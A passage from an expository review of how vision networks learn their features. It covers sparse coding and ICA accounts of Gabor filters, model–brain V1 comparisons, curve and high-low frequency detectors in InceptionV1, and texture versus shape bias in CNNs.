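If both codes reconstruct the patch equally well, the squared cost is the same for both, while each of the other costs is lower for the concentrated code. Olshausen and Field credit George Harpur with a probabilistic interpretation, in which the cost is the negative logarithm of a coefficient's prior probability under the model. A squared cost corresponds to a Gaussian distribution, and an absolute-value cost to an exponential distribution with heavier tails. The method therefore assumes heavy-tailed outputs, which are also a property of the images.

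Learning alternates between two steps. In the first, the basis functions stay fixed and the coefficients for each patch change until E stops falling:

change in aᵢ ∝ bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σᵢ) S′(aᵢ/σᵢ).

Here bᵢ measures how well φᵢ matches the patch, and Cᵢⱼ measures the overlap between φᵢ and φⱼ, so functions that could explain the same structure compete for it. The last term pushes every coefficient towards zero. For a single basis function of length 1, with the absolute-value cost and λ = 0.5, minimising E subtracts 0.25 from the size of the match, stopping at 0. A match of 1 gives a coefficient of 0.75, and any match of 0.25 or less gives exactly 0.

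In the second step, the coefficients stay fixed and each basis function moves slightly towards the part of the image that the reconstruction missed, in proportion to its coefficient. The algorithm also rescales the functions to keep the coefficients' variances equal. Otherwise it could lower the activity penalty just by making the functions larger and the coefficients smaller.

In their *Nature* experiment, Olshausen and Field used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 × 512 pixels. They trained 192 basis functions, starting from random values, on patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and the functions settled after about 400,000 presentations. The vast majority became localised and oriented, at several scales. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and they were 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2. The learned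 functions are therefore a good match in kind for the cells' receptive fields, but they are stubbier.

Two controls make it less likely that the algorithm produces Gabor-like filters whatever its input. It learned single pixels when trained on artificial images made of a few isolated pixels, and gratings when trained on sums of a few full-width gratings. Random basis functions also gave somewhat sparse coefficients, with a kurtosis of 7, because the algorithm's first step makes any code sparser. After training on photographs, the kurtosis was 20.

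### Independent components

Bell and Sejnowski started from Barlow's criterion instead and looked for filters whose outputs are statistically independent. This is a stronger demand than a lack of correlation. Suppose two causes s₁ and s₂ are independent, each with the distribution from the kurtosis example, and that two filters compute

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

The outputs u and v are uncorrelated but dependent, because if u is 0.71, exactly one cause is active and v must be 0.71 or −0.71. Only a rotation back to s₁ and s₂ makes the outputs independent. Mixing also halves the kurtosis, from 7 to 3.5, so in this example the independent axes are also the sparsest. This is why a method that seeks independence and one that seeks sparseness can arrive at similar filters. With Gaussian causes, every rotation would be equally independent, so independence could not identify the original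 causes.

Their algorithm passes each filter's output through an S-shaped function and adjusts the weights to maximise the joint entropy of the results. When the causes are heavy-tailed, this usually finds the independent components. They applied it to 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four scenes of trees and leaves. Most of the resulting filters were localised and oriented, and some resembled Gabors. The rest included localised checkerboards and one filter for overall brightness. Random starting weights and unwhitened data gave similar results.

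Independent component analysis computes each response with a fixed linear filter, like a first-layer filter before its activation function, and has only as many filters as pixels. In sparse coding, responses result from competition among basis functions, which can outnumber the pixels. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) proposes this overcomplete case as a model of V1.

It is less clear whether Gabor-like filters are more efficient. *Natural Image Coding in V1* compares independent components of colour images with principal components and random decorrelating filters. Only the independent components are localised and oriented, but their shape gives no clear advantage in reducing redundancy. Efficiency in Barlow's sense is therefore a weak explanation for why brains or networks have such filters. Like the independent components, the principal components contrast opposite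 colours, so pairwise statistics can account for colour-contrast filters, though not for their small size.

The match to biology is also looser than it looks in pictures of the filters. Ringach found important differences between the receptive fields of macaque simple cells and the components that the method learns, according to *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*.

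### Networks trained to classify

AlexNet's loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss doesn't reward reconstructing the image or keeping units quiet, and the network can discard any information it doesn't need to predict the label. ReLU produces zeros, but a filter whose outputs are spread symmetrically around zero still responds to half of all patches. The usual penalty on large weights is squared, so it favours no particular axes, like the squared cost in the table. Sparse coding shows that Gabors are a good solution to one problem about natural images, but classifiers are trained to solve a different one.

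The experiments by Chowers and Weiss partly support the explanation. Networks that memorised random labels kept nearly the same energy profile, so the images and the training procedure matter more than the task. But deep networks also worked with a random first layer, so they hardly need an efficient code there. Image statistics alone also don't determine the filters, because the local learning rule in *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis* produced quite different ones from natural images.

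### Other explanations

Photographs with scrambled phases are useful for comparing the theories because they keep every pairwise correlation but contain no edges. Sparse coding and independent component analysis both predict that training on these images should not produce localised filters.

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, make the same prediction for classifiers. They trained fully connected networks, which have no built-in preference for nearby pixels, to distinguish artificial images with different correlation lengths. The networks developed localised receptive fields when the images had non-Gaussian structure, but not when the images were Gaussian with the same pairwise correlations. Neither a sparsity term nor convolution is therefore needed to explain why filters are local. However, the images were much simpler than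 photographs, and localised receptive fields are not necessarily oriented.

In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) studied where in a network oriented filters appear. They trained convolutional networks to classify small photographs and varied the number of channels in an early layer representing the optic nerve. When this layer had few channels, it learned round filters that compare a centre with its surroundings, as cells in the retina do, and oriented filters appeared in the next layer. Without this bottleneck, oriented filters appeared earlier. The theory predicts that widening one layer moves the Gabors even if the images stay the same. This fits LGN-CNN, where adding a single-filter layer in front moved the Gabors to the second layer, but the theory assumes that a classifier will learn edge filters somewhere.

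*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a network whose output does not change under a group of transformations must have weights that form the Fourier transform of that group. For shifts, these weights are waves. If a cosine wave and a sine wave of the same frequency have responses p and q to an image, a shift by an angle α changes the responses to p cos α − q sin α and p sin α + q cos α, but the sum of their squares remains p² + q². A network can therefore recognise a pattern regardless of its position by combining such pairs.

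The invariance theory therefore predicts waves from scrambled photographs as well as ordinary ones, and different filters if the task requires invariance to something other than shifts. On its own, it predicts waves that span the whole image, and it yields Gabors only with a further limit on their size. The random-label networks are also hard to reconcile with it. Memorising an arbitrary label for each picture should require little invariance of any kind, yet the first layer of these networks still has the usual sensitivities.

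Scale-space theory derives the best first filters mathematically from symmetry, without any learning. It starts from axioms about how a vision system should behave when an image is, for example, shifted or enlarged, and arrives at a family of Gaussian bell curves and their derivatives. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) summarises this result and uses the theory to model eight depthwise kernels found throughout a network's layers. On small grids, Gaussian derivatives and Gabor filters are hard to tell apart. For example, the first derivative with σ = 1 is x·exp(−x²/2), up to sign, and its values at integer x from −2 to 2 are −0.27, −0.61, 0, 0.61 and 0.27. The middle row of the worked Gabor in the previous section was 0, −0.61, 0, 0.61, 0.

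The axioms do not depend on particular images, so they lead to the same filters for photographs and for scrambled photographs. If a network trained on scrambled photographs learned waves instead of these filters, the theory could still be right about which filters a vision system ought to have, but it would not explain why trained networks have them.

Training on noisy images can make a network's units sparse even when the loss has no sparsity term. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained networks to reconstruct small photographs from copies with random noise added. The units became sparse, and their receptive fields resembled biological ones. Noise in the input reaches the output through every active unit, but a ReLU unit well below its threshold outputs zero despite the noise. A network can therefore lower its error by keeping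 a unit inactive unless the pattern it detects is present. If this explanation is right, sparseness should increase with the amount of noise in training. The explanation doesn't cover Gabors in classifiers trained on clean photographs, unless some other randomness in training has the same effect.

These theories are partly compatible. Non-Gaussian structure could explain why filters are local, and a bottleneck could explain which layer they appear in. The theories disagree most over whether the filters depend on the images or follow from symmetry alone.

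### Does training bring a network closer to visual cortex?

In April 2026 an independent researcher reported that the first layer of a small convolutional network trained by backpropagation resembled V1 less than that of an untrained network. If simple cells and first-layer filters have a common cause, training should increase the resemblance. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared networks trained on 32 × 32 pixel images with functional MRI scans of three people who had looked at 720 photographs of objects. It used representational similarity analysis, which measures how different the responses to each pair of photographs are, first in the network and then in the brain, and correlates the two sets of differences. The first layer scored 0.053 against V1 in the untrained network and 0.022 in the trained one.

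Leutenegger (2026) found in *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* that training with backpropagation removed 90% of a network's alignment score with early visual cortex in the first pass through the data. The paper also claimed that two learning rules, both more biologically plausible than backpropagation, preserved much of the alignment, but a correction later traced this result to a software error.

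The result depended on image size. The networks had learned from 32-pixel images, but the comparison used 224-pixel versions of the photographs. Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, repeated the comparison at six sizes. The trained and untrained networks were level at 32 pixels, and the gap grew steadily to 0.030 at 224. Two networks trained at 224 pixels also matched V1 best at low resolution, which suggests that a mismatch between training and test size does not explain the gap. The gap remained when 32-pixel versions of the photographs were enlarged, which adds no detail. The average brightness of each photograph, a single number, matched V1 as well as the untrained network did, with a score of 0.054.

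*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) concluded in November that the size effect depended on how the data were prepared. The paper measured the difference between two response patterns as 1 minus their correlation, which is sensitive to each unit's average activity. Suppose three units have average responses of 10, 1.5 and 1.5 over all photographs, and they respond to one photograph with 11, 1 and 2 and to another with 9, 2 and 1. The two patterns have a correlation of 0.98 because the first unit is always the most active. Subtracting each unit's average changes the correlation to −1.

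With each unit standardised, the trained network was slightly ahead at 224 pixels, by 0.011, and the effect of image size nearly vanished. The untrained network still did better under other reasonable choices, including plain Euclidean distance. Across 28 distinct analyses of these scans, the untrained network was clearly ahead in 5 and clearly behind in 9, and the other 14 were inconclusive. Leutenegger also used regression to predict the activity of each small volume of V1 from the network's first-layer responses, and the trained network did better in both this dataset and a second one with eight people.

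The regression is better evidence that training does not harm the match, though all four papers come from the same author and mostly use the same small network. It has little bearing on Gabor filters, partly because the network's filters are only 3 × 3 pixels, too small for a recognisable Gabor. A bank of real Gabor filters, included as a control, predicted V1 activity in the first dataset with a correlation of at most 0.02, while local brightness and contrast reached 0.11 and beat every network. These scans can't settle whether a network has learned simple cells, because a standard model of simple cells scores close to zero on them.

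## Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors

Displaying a unit's weights as a picture works only in the first layer, so claims about what later units detect need other evidence. Researchers at OpenAI spent months collecting such evidence for ten units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves. The units are in mixed3b, the fifth layer from the input, and each responds most strongly to a curve with a radius of about 60 pixels at its own orientation. InceptionV1 was trained to name objects and animals, with no direct reward for detecting curves. Olah and colleagues consider curve detectors a useful test case because they lie between edge filters, which researchers broadly accept, and detectors for faces or ears, which many doubt.

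### Evidence that the units detect curves

Feature visualisation finds an image that excites a unit strongly by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels a little to raise the unit's activation. Everything in the final image is there because it made the unit respond more, so the method shows what causes the response, not only what correlates with it. For the ten units, the final image always showed a curve. This remained true when the team optimised several images at once and rewarded them for differing from each other, which tends to reveal any second pattern that excites the unit.

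Such images are extreme, and a unit could behave differently at ordinary levels of activation, so the team sampled photographs at every level for one of the ten, unit 379. Curves like the synthesised one gave the strongest responses, and curves that were too flat or slightly turned gave weaker ones. Straight lines mostly gave a value near zero before ReLU, as did some curves turned by about 45 degrees. Curves turned further gave the most negative values.

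Many of the photographs that activate unit 379 most strongly show clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. To check, the team multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to get each unit's contribution at every position. The contributions came from the curves in the photographs.

One member of the team also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the unit's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves of a clearly different orientation and images with no curve. Activation separated these groups well. He had labeled many weakly exciting images as having no curve, but the team found faint curves in them by examining the contributions to the unit's activation, and suggested that the unit detects such curves better than a person does. That argument is partly circular, because it uses the unit's own inputs to correct the labels that were meant to check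 the unit.

Unit 379 is active in about 11% of cases, and its positive activations roughly follow an exponential distribution, so weak responses are far more common than strong ones. In such a distribution, only 5% of the positive activations are more than three times the mean, but they make up 20% of the total activation. The team argues that total activation matters more for the rest of the network than the number of cases. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output. The team attributes the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images, which is the weakest part of its case because that is a large share to explain that way.

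Because drawings allow more control than photographs, the team drew curves of many radii and orientations. The best ones raised the response to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The units responded to a wide range of radii but only a narrow range of orientations, and colouring or filling in a shape hardly affected the response. A straight edge, which is a curve of infinite radius, produced a partial response at the right orientation. To test whether any shape with the right orientation would do, the team drew sharp corners and gradually rounded them, and the response grew as the corners became rounder. However, tiny changes in a drawing sometimes shifted the response by several standard deviations, so the detectors are less stable than the synthesised images suggest.

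Rotating a photograph that excited one unit made that unit's response fall off along a bell-shaped curve, and the unit for the next orientation began to respond. This is good evidence that the ten units detect rotated versions of one pattern.

### From edges to curves

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in stages. The third layer combines the second layer's edge detectors into line detectors and a few detectors for tiny curves. The line detectors make up about a quarter of the third layer's units. The fourth layer has early curve detectors, which also respond weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees. The ten curve detectors in the fifth layer combine these early detectors and don't respond to the turned curve.

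The weights from an early curve detector to a later one form a 5 × 5 grid. For two units of the same orientation, Olah and colleagues found strong positive weights in the shape of the curve itself, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later unit therefore responds when there is a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. A simplified grid for an arch, with invented numbers, shows how this works:

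| | x = −2 | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| y = 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| y = 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| y = −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| y = −2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

If the early detector gives 1 at the five points of an arch and 0 elsewhere, the response is 5. A straight line along the top row might excite the early detector half as much at each point, which gives 1.3. A texture that excites the early detector everywhere gives only 1, because the small negative weights nearly cancel the positive ones. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, so they lower the response. The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation from one curve detector to the next.

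These grids simplify the real computation. InceptionV1 uses two convolutions with a ReLU between them for this step, but Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights of the two convolutions together and ignored the ReLU. They also found many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

To test their account, the researchers wrote the weights themselves. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, leading up to curve detectors. The replacement has about 50,000 weights, which one researcher set without looking at the originals. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares the two sets of units on drawn curves and reports that the handwritten ones approximate the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations, but handle colours and textures less well.

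The experiment shows that the algorithm the team read from the weights is enough to detect curves. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 does nothing else with these units, because the handwritten circuit lacks a property of the natural units. Some of the smaller weights may supply that property.

### The comparison with other networks

Olah and colleagues based their universality claim on curve detectors and the less familiar high-low frequency detectors. They showed units of both types side by side from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 (a 19-layer convolutional network) and ResNetV2-50. They also reported seeing a couple of such low-level features in InceptionV3, in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch, and in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes rather than objects.

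The comparison is qualitative, with no matching score, and Olah and colleagues call their evidence anecdotal. A layer has hundreds of units, so someone searching it for a curve detector has a good chance of finding a unit that resembles one. Olah and colleagues describe a stricter test, which would first show that the same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models, and then that the same pattern of weights connects them. The OpenAI team planned a separate paper comparing curve detectors across models, but the published series does not include one.

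Curve detectors in InceptionV1 and many other models, including some trained on Places365, respond slightly more when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. This makes the resemblance between them more convincing, because a researcher searching for curve detectors would have no reason to pick units with this quirk, so selection is unlikely to explain why it recurs. Its cause is unknown. The models may learn it from photographs, which contain many curves with perpendicular lines, such as wheels with spokes and clock faces with markings, or it could be a side effect of an easy way to build curves out of edges.

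The claim that the same features form across tasks may be too broad, because the networks compared all learned to classify photographs. Olah observed that networks trained to play Atari games seem largely to lack units with a recognisable meaning, unlike networks trained on ImageNet.

### High-low frequency detectors

High-low frequency detectors are better evidence than curve detectors that the method can find features nobody was looking for. Anyone designing a vision system might include curve detectors, and neuroscientists had already found them in animals. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) describes fifteen units in mixed3a, the layer before the one containing the ten curve detectors. Each unit responds to fine texture on one side of its receptive field and coarse or smooth texture on the other.

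Many of the photographs that excite high-low frequency detectors show a sharply focused object in front of a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. The units also respond to the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, where nothing is out of focus, and to changes of texture that are not the edge of an object. Schubert and colleagues drew patterns with different frequencies on the two sides and varied the angle and the ratio of the frequencies. Each of the fifteen units responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together they covered the full circle.

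The orientation could come from earlier units that already detect a change of texture in one direction, or from the way the weights arrange earlier units that have no preferred direction. To find out which, Schubert and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights by a few groups of units, each with its own spatial pattern. They found the same two groups feeding all fifteen detectors. One responds to fine texture and the other to coarse texture, and both respond in mostly the same way whatever the angle.

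Let F be the response of the fine-texture group and C that of the coarse-texture group, on the left and right of the receptive field. A detector for fine texture on the left then computes approximately

response = F_left − F_right + C_right − C_left.

With fine texture on the left and coarse on the right, F_left and C_right are 1 and the others 0, so the response is 2. Fine texture on both sides gives 1 − 1 = 0. Swapping the two sides gives −2, which ReLU turns into 0. A unit in the next layer can add the outputs of this detector and its mirror image, and so respond to a change of texture in either direction. Of the 20 units in mixed3b with the strongest connections to the fifteen detectors, eight help to detect boundaries, and they often ignore which side has the finer texture.

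Schubert and colleagues found units similar to InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, and displayed each next to its most similar counterpart in InceptionV1. In every network, the detectors cover all orientations. They lie between 29% and 33% of the way through each network, but this narrow range overstates the precision, because a shift of one layer in AlexNet would change its figure by more than 12 percentage points. In an AlexNet trained on Places, Schubert and colleagues found only some candidates, for three directions of change.

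The evidence about how other networks build these detectors is stronger. Schubert and colleagues repeated the factorisation in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and again found one group for fine texture and one for coarse, with nearly opposite spatial patterns. InceptionV1 passes its channels through a narrow intermediate step at this point, which could favour a simple two-part structure, but the structure also appears in networks without one. These results come close to the stricter test that Olah and colleagues proposed, although Schubert and colleagues chose to extract two groups and identified them partly by how their synthesised images look. The factorisation also treats the network as linear, which they acknowledge is not a great approximation.

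### Blur in AlexNet and in macaque cortex

*Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (Entezari and Bair, 2019) described what looks like the same kind of unit a few months before Olah and colleagues published their essay. It started from a macaque experiment in *Joint coding of shape and blur in area V4* (Oleskiw, Nowack and Pasupathy, 2018). Some cells in V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex, respond best to a particular shape with a particular amount of blur at its border. The size, brightness and curvature of the shapes did not explain this preference.

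Entezari and Bair showed AlexNet a similar set of 51 shapes, at up to eight rotations and seven levels of blur (2,534 images). By their looser criterion, a unit was blur-selective if its strongest response came at an intermediate level of blur and its average response at that level exceeded its averages for the sharpest and the blurriest shapes. In AlexNet's second layer, 28 of 256 units (11%) met this criterion. Seven met a stricter one, which required the average at the intermediate level to exceed every individual response to the sharpest and blurriest shapes.

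Most of those seven units responded to blurred regions. Only one responded most to a border between a blurred and a sharp region. Entezari and Bair realised that their test would miss most units of this type, because blurring a shape raises the response in one half of the receptive field and lowers it in the other, so the two effects can cancel. They therefore looked at the photographs that most excited or suppressed each of the 256 units, and judged that 36 units (14%) mainly detect borders between blurred and sharp regions.

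These are probably AlexNet's high-low frequency detectors, since Schubert and colleagues found theirs in the same layer, though neither group matched its units against the other's. Two teams with different methods and interests found the same kind of unit, which makes it less likely that either imagined it. The fifteen units in InceptionV1 are about 6% of a layer of 256, versus 14% in AlexNet, but these figures are hard to compare because both depend on a person's judgment of which units to count.

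The connection with the brain is more tentative. V4 cells that prefer a blurred outline may not detect borders between fine and coarse texture, and the V4 experiment used only simple shapes. According to Entezari and Bair, roughly 20% of units are blur-selective in both V4 and AlexNet, but the share in AlexNet varies greatly with the layer and the criterion. Their prediction that V4 contains detectors for borders between blurred and sharp regions remained untested.

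Entezari and Bair point to cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to borders between textures, whatever the orientation of the pattern within each texture. The fine-texture group in InceptionV1 also responds regardless of the pattern's angle. But Entezari and Bair also cite a major study of macaques which concluded that V2, the area after V1, is probably not directly involved in processing shapes defined by texture. Olah and colleagues wrote that using artificial networks to predict an unknown biological feature would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

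### Missing curves and the problem of counting

Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors are not a random sample of units. Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, with much better coverage in the early layers. The team studied the ten curve detectors in depth because they seemed clear and tractable, so their recurrence in other networks gives little indication of how often the less clear majority of units recurs. Olah and colleagues left open whether the low-level features they compared are typical.

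Olah and colleagues wrote that the curve detectors together cover all 360 degrees, but the tuning measurements for the ten units show two large gaps and some smaller ones. Some units in the same layer respond to curves in two very different orientations. These double-curve units partly fill the gaps, but they look polysemantic, and a search for single-curve detectors would exclude them.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, suspected that the missing orientations were in superposition. She trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's responses to photographs. The dictionary for mixed3b was eight times as large as the group of units it described. She then tested the dictionary entries with the same kind of drawn curves that the OpenAI team had used. Some entries closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations that no single unit detects.

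Gorton also examined one double-curve unit. It separated mainly into three entries, one for each of the two curves and one that still responded to both. She suspected that the double entry was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty increased, the double entry weakened and the two single entries strengthened. This supports her suspicion, but it also shows that the list of features depends on a setting that the researcher chooses. Gorton presents her results as early examples and does not claim to have tested the pattern systematically. She studied only one network, so other networks may not have the same missing curves.

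Because of superposition, a count of matching units can understate what two networks share, as can the alignment scores. For example, a double-curve unit may partly match two units in the other network without matching either well.

Two complete families without any superposition can also fail to match. Suppose two networks each have ten curve detectors spaced 36 degrees apart, but one family is rotated 18 degrees relative to the other. Each detector's response falls off as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 degrees, so it is nearly zero 45 degrees from its peak. Over curves of all orientations, every unit's correlation with its best match is about 0.65, so counting only pairs above 0.7 would reveal no shared curve detectors. Linear alignment raises the correlation to about 0.88.

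## Texture detectors and the reliance on texture

A texture detector responds to a pattern that fills an area, such as fur, scales or hatching. Unlike a curve detector, which depends on how edges are arranged, it responds wherever the individual hairs or lines lie. The simplest way to build one is to pool, or add up, the responses of earlier units over the area.

The simplified curve detector in the previous section output 5 for an arch and 1 for a texture that excited the early detector at all 25 positions. If every weight is 0.2 instead, the unit outputs 5 for the texture and 1 for the arch. Shuffling the 25 responses doesn't change either output, so the unit can't detect how they are arranged.

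A texture unit can use colour in the same way. Let E be the average response of an edge channel over the area and C the average response of a channel for brown, each between 0 and 1. A unit that computes ReLU(E + C − 1) gives 1 for brown stripes that fill the area, and 0 for grey stripes or plain brown. In InceptionV1, units for hatching and for fine or coarse texture appear from the third layer onward. The fifth layer has units for fur that parts like the hair on a head. These units do more than pool, because their weights also specify the direction of the fur on each side of the parting.

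Debates about texture often conflate three claims: that vision networks contain texture units, that they use texture to classify images, and that they rely on texture more than shape when the two suggest different classes. The first is the least disputed, and the most direct evidence for it comes from network dissection, which counts the units that match each concept in a named list. But a network could have many texture units that hardly affect its output, and a network that uses texture could depend even more on shape.

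### Recreating a texture from correlations

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, passed photographs of textures through VGG-19 and summarised each layer's responses in a table called a Gram matrix:

G_ij = Σₖ F_ik F_jk,

where F_ik is the response of channel i at position k. The entry G_ij is large if channels i and j respond strongly in the same places, so it is a correlation without the usual subtraction of means. Because the sum runs over all positions, the table keeps no record of where anything was.

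Suppose a layer has four positions, and its stripe and brown channels both have activations 1, 1, 0, 0. Their entry in the Gram matrix is 2. If the brown channel's activations are 0, 0, 1, 1, the entry is 0, although each channel's average is still 0.5. The Gram matrix can therefore distinguish brown stripes from grey stripes beside a plain brown patch, which the channel averages cannot.

To make a new texture, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted its pixels, but not the network's weights, until the image's Gram matrices matched those of the photograph. Matching only the first layer gave little more than noise with the right mix of frequencies, like the phase-scrambled photographs described earlier. Matching every layer up to the fourth of VGG-19's five pooling layers gave textures almost indistinguishable from the originals, though the method sometimes failed on very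 regular ones such as brick walls. When they applied the method to an ordinary photograph, the result kept local pieces of the scene but lost their arrangement.

A version with about 10,000 numbers worked nearly as well as the full set of matrices, which has about 852,000 entries. This suggests that the method does not simply reproduce the original image, even though the full set has far more entries than the roughly 197,000 values in a 256 × 256 colour image.

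Successful texture synthesis is poor evidence that a network has learned texture detectors, because correlations between channels seem to summarise texture well for many sets of filters. Gatys and colleagues found that synthesis failed when VGG-19 had random weights, and took this as a sign that the learned features are crucial. However, *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) obtained high-quality textures from a single layer of untrained filters.

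### Whether texture is enough to classify

Gatys and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to name the objects in ImageNet photographs from the Gram matrices alone. With those from the last pooling layer, the classifier had the correct label among its top five guesses for 87.7% of images, compared with 88.6% for VGG-19 itself. The receptive field at that layer is 268 pixels wide, by the formula given earlier, and the images were only 224 pixels wide. A single unit there could therefore respond to the shape of a whole object, and the Gram matrix would preserve that response, so the result doesn't show that texture is nearly all a classifier needs.

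BagNets, designed by Brendel and Bethge, are variants of ResNet-50 whose receptive fields are at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that they reach top-five accuracies on ImageNet of 70.0%, 80.3% and 86.4% respectively, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Small patches are therefore enough to label most ImageNet photographs, though an ordinary network may still use larger structures.

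### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues made images that combine the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures from the same 16 categories, and kept only pictures that all four networks in the test classified correctly. They then used style transfer, an extension of the Gram-matrix method, which changes an image until its Gram matrices match those of the texture picture, while the responses it produces in a higher layer stay close to those produced by the object picture. This gave them 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category.

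Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern to cut short further processing, and clicked on one of 16 category icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The score, which researchers call shape bias, is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People followed the shape in 95.9% of these answers, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Although GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) has curve detectors, it did not usually classify by shape, at least on these images.

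Telling people to ignore the texture barely changed their answers, and even those told to ignore the shape gave many shape answers. In another control, Geirhos and colleagues filled object outlines with texture instead of using style transfer. The networks were still biased towards texture, but less strongly.

The shape bias score leaves out answers that match neither shape nor texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports a replication in which ResNet-50's answers matched the shape in 11.7% of cases and the texture in 48.4%. Its shape bias of 19.5% is therefore based on only about 60% of its answers.

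### Training on restyled images

Geirhos and colleagues next gave every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made its texture useless for predicting the label. They used a different style-transfer algorithm from the one used for the test images, so that a network couldn't succeed by learning the quirks of one method. ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. The architecture can evidently learn to classify by shape, but ordinary ImageNet training doesn't make it do so. A BagNet with 9-pixel receptive fields reached only 10.0% top-five accuracy on the restyled pictures, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50, which confirms that small patches were no longer enough to classify them.

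The benefits for other tasks are less clear than the change in shape bias. On a benchmark of 15 kinds of image damage, the network trained only on restyled pictures had an error score of 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. Training on both restyled and ordinary pictures lowered the score to 69.3. If shape-based classification by itself made networks robust, the network trained only on restyled pictures should have improved too.

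### What changes the preference

Hermann and colleagues produced a large shift toward shape without any paintings. ImageNet training usually uses random crops, some as small as 8% of the picture, which often cut off an object's outline but leave its texture. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Returning to random crops, they added colour distortion, blur and noise, excluded small crops, then strengthened the distortions and trained for longer. Together, these changes raised shape bias to 62.2% but reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.6% to 71.1%.

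The training objective had smaller effects. A ResNet-50 trained to predict a picture's rotation had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels. SimCLR, a self-supervised method that uses altered copies of photographs, reached 37.0%. But a network trained on labels reached 40.4% when its training photographs were altered in the same way, so SimCLR's advantage probably came from the alterations.

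Results for image-and-text models suggest that the training objective plays a larger role. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), a large CLIP transformer had a shape bias of 59.8%, which dropped to 32.1% in the version fine-tuned on ImageNet. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) also finds a drop after ordinary fine-tuning, but no drop when fine-tuning on ImageNet keeps CLIP's original task of matching images with text. That task therefore seems to favour shape more than predicting ImageNet labels does. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar shift towards shape when language guides the training of networks on small images.

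The effect of architecture is harder to isolate. When Hermann and colleagues replaced the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention over small neighbourhoods, the network's shape bias was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the convolutional version. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021) reports 26.2% for ResNet-50, 29.4% for a tiny vision transformer and 55.4% for a large one. The gap between ResNet-50 and the tiny transformer means little, since published figures for different copies of ResNet-50 vary by nearly 7 percentage points.

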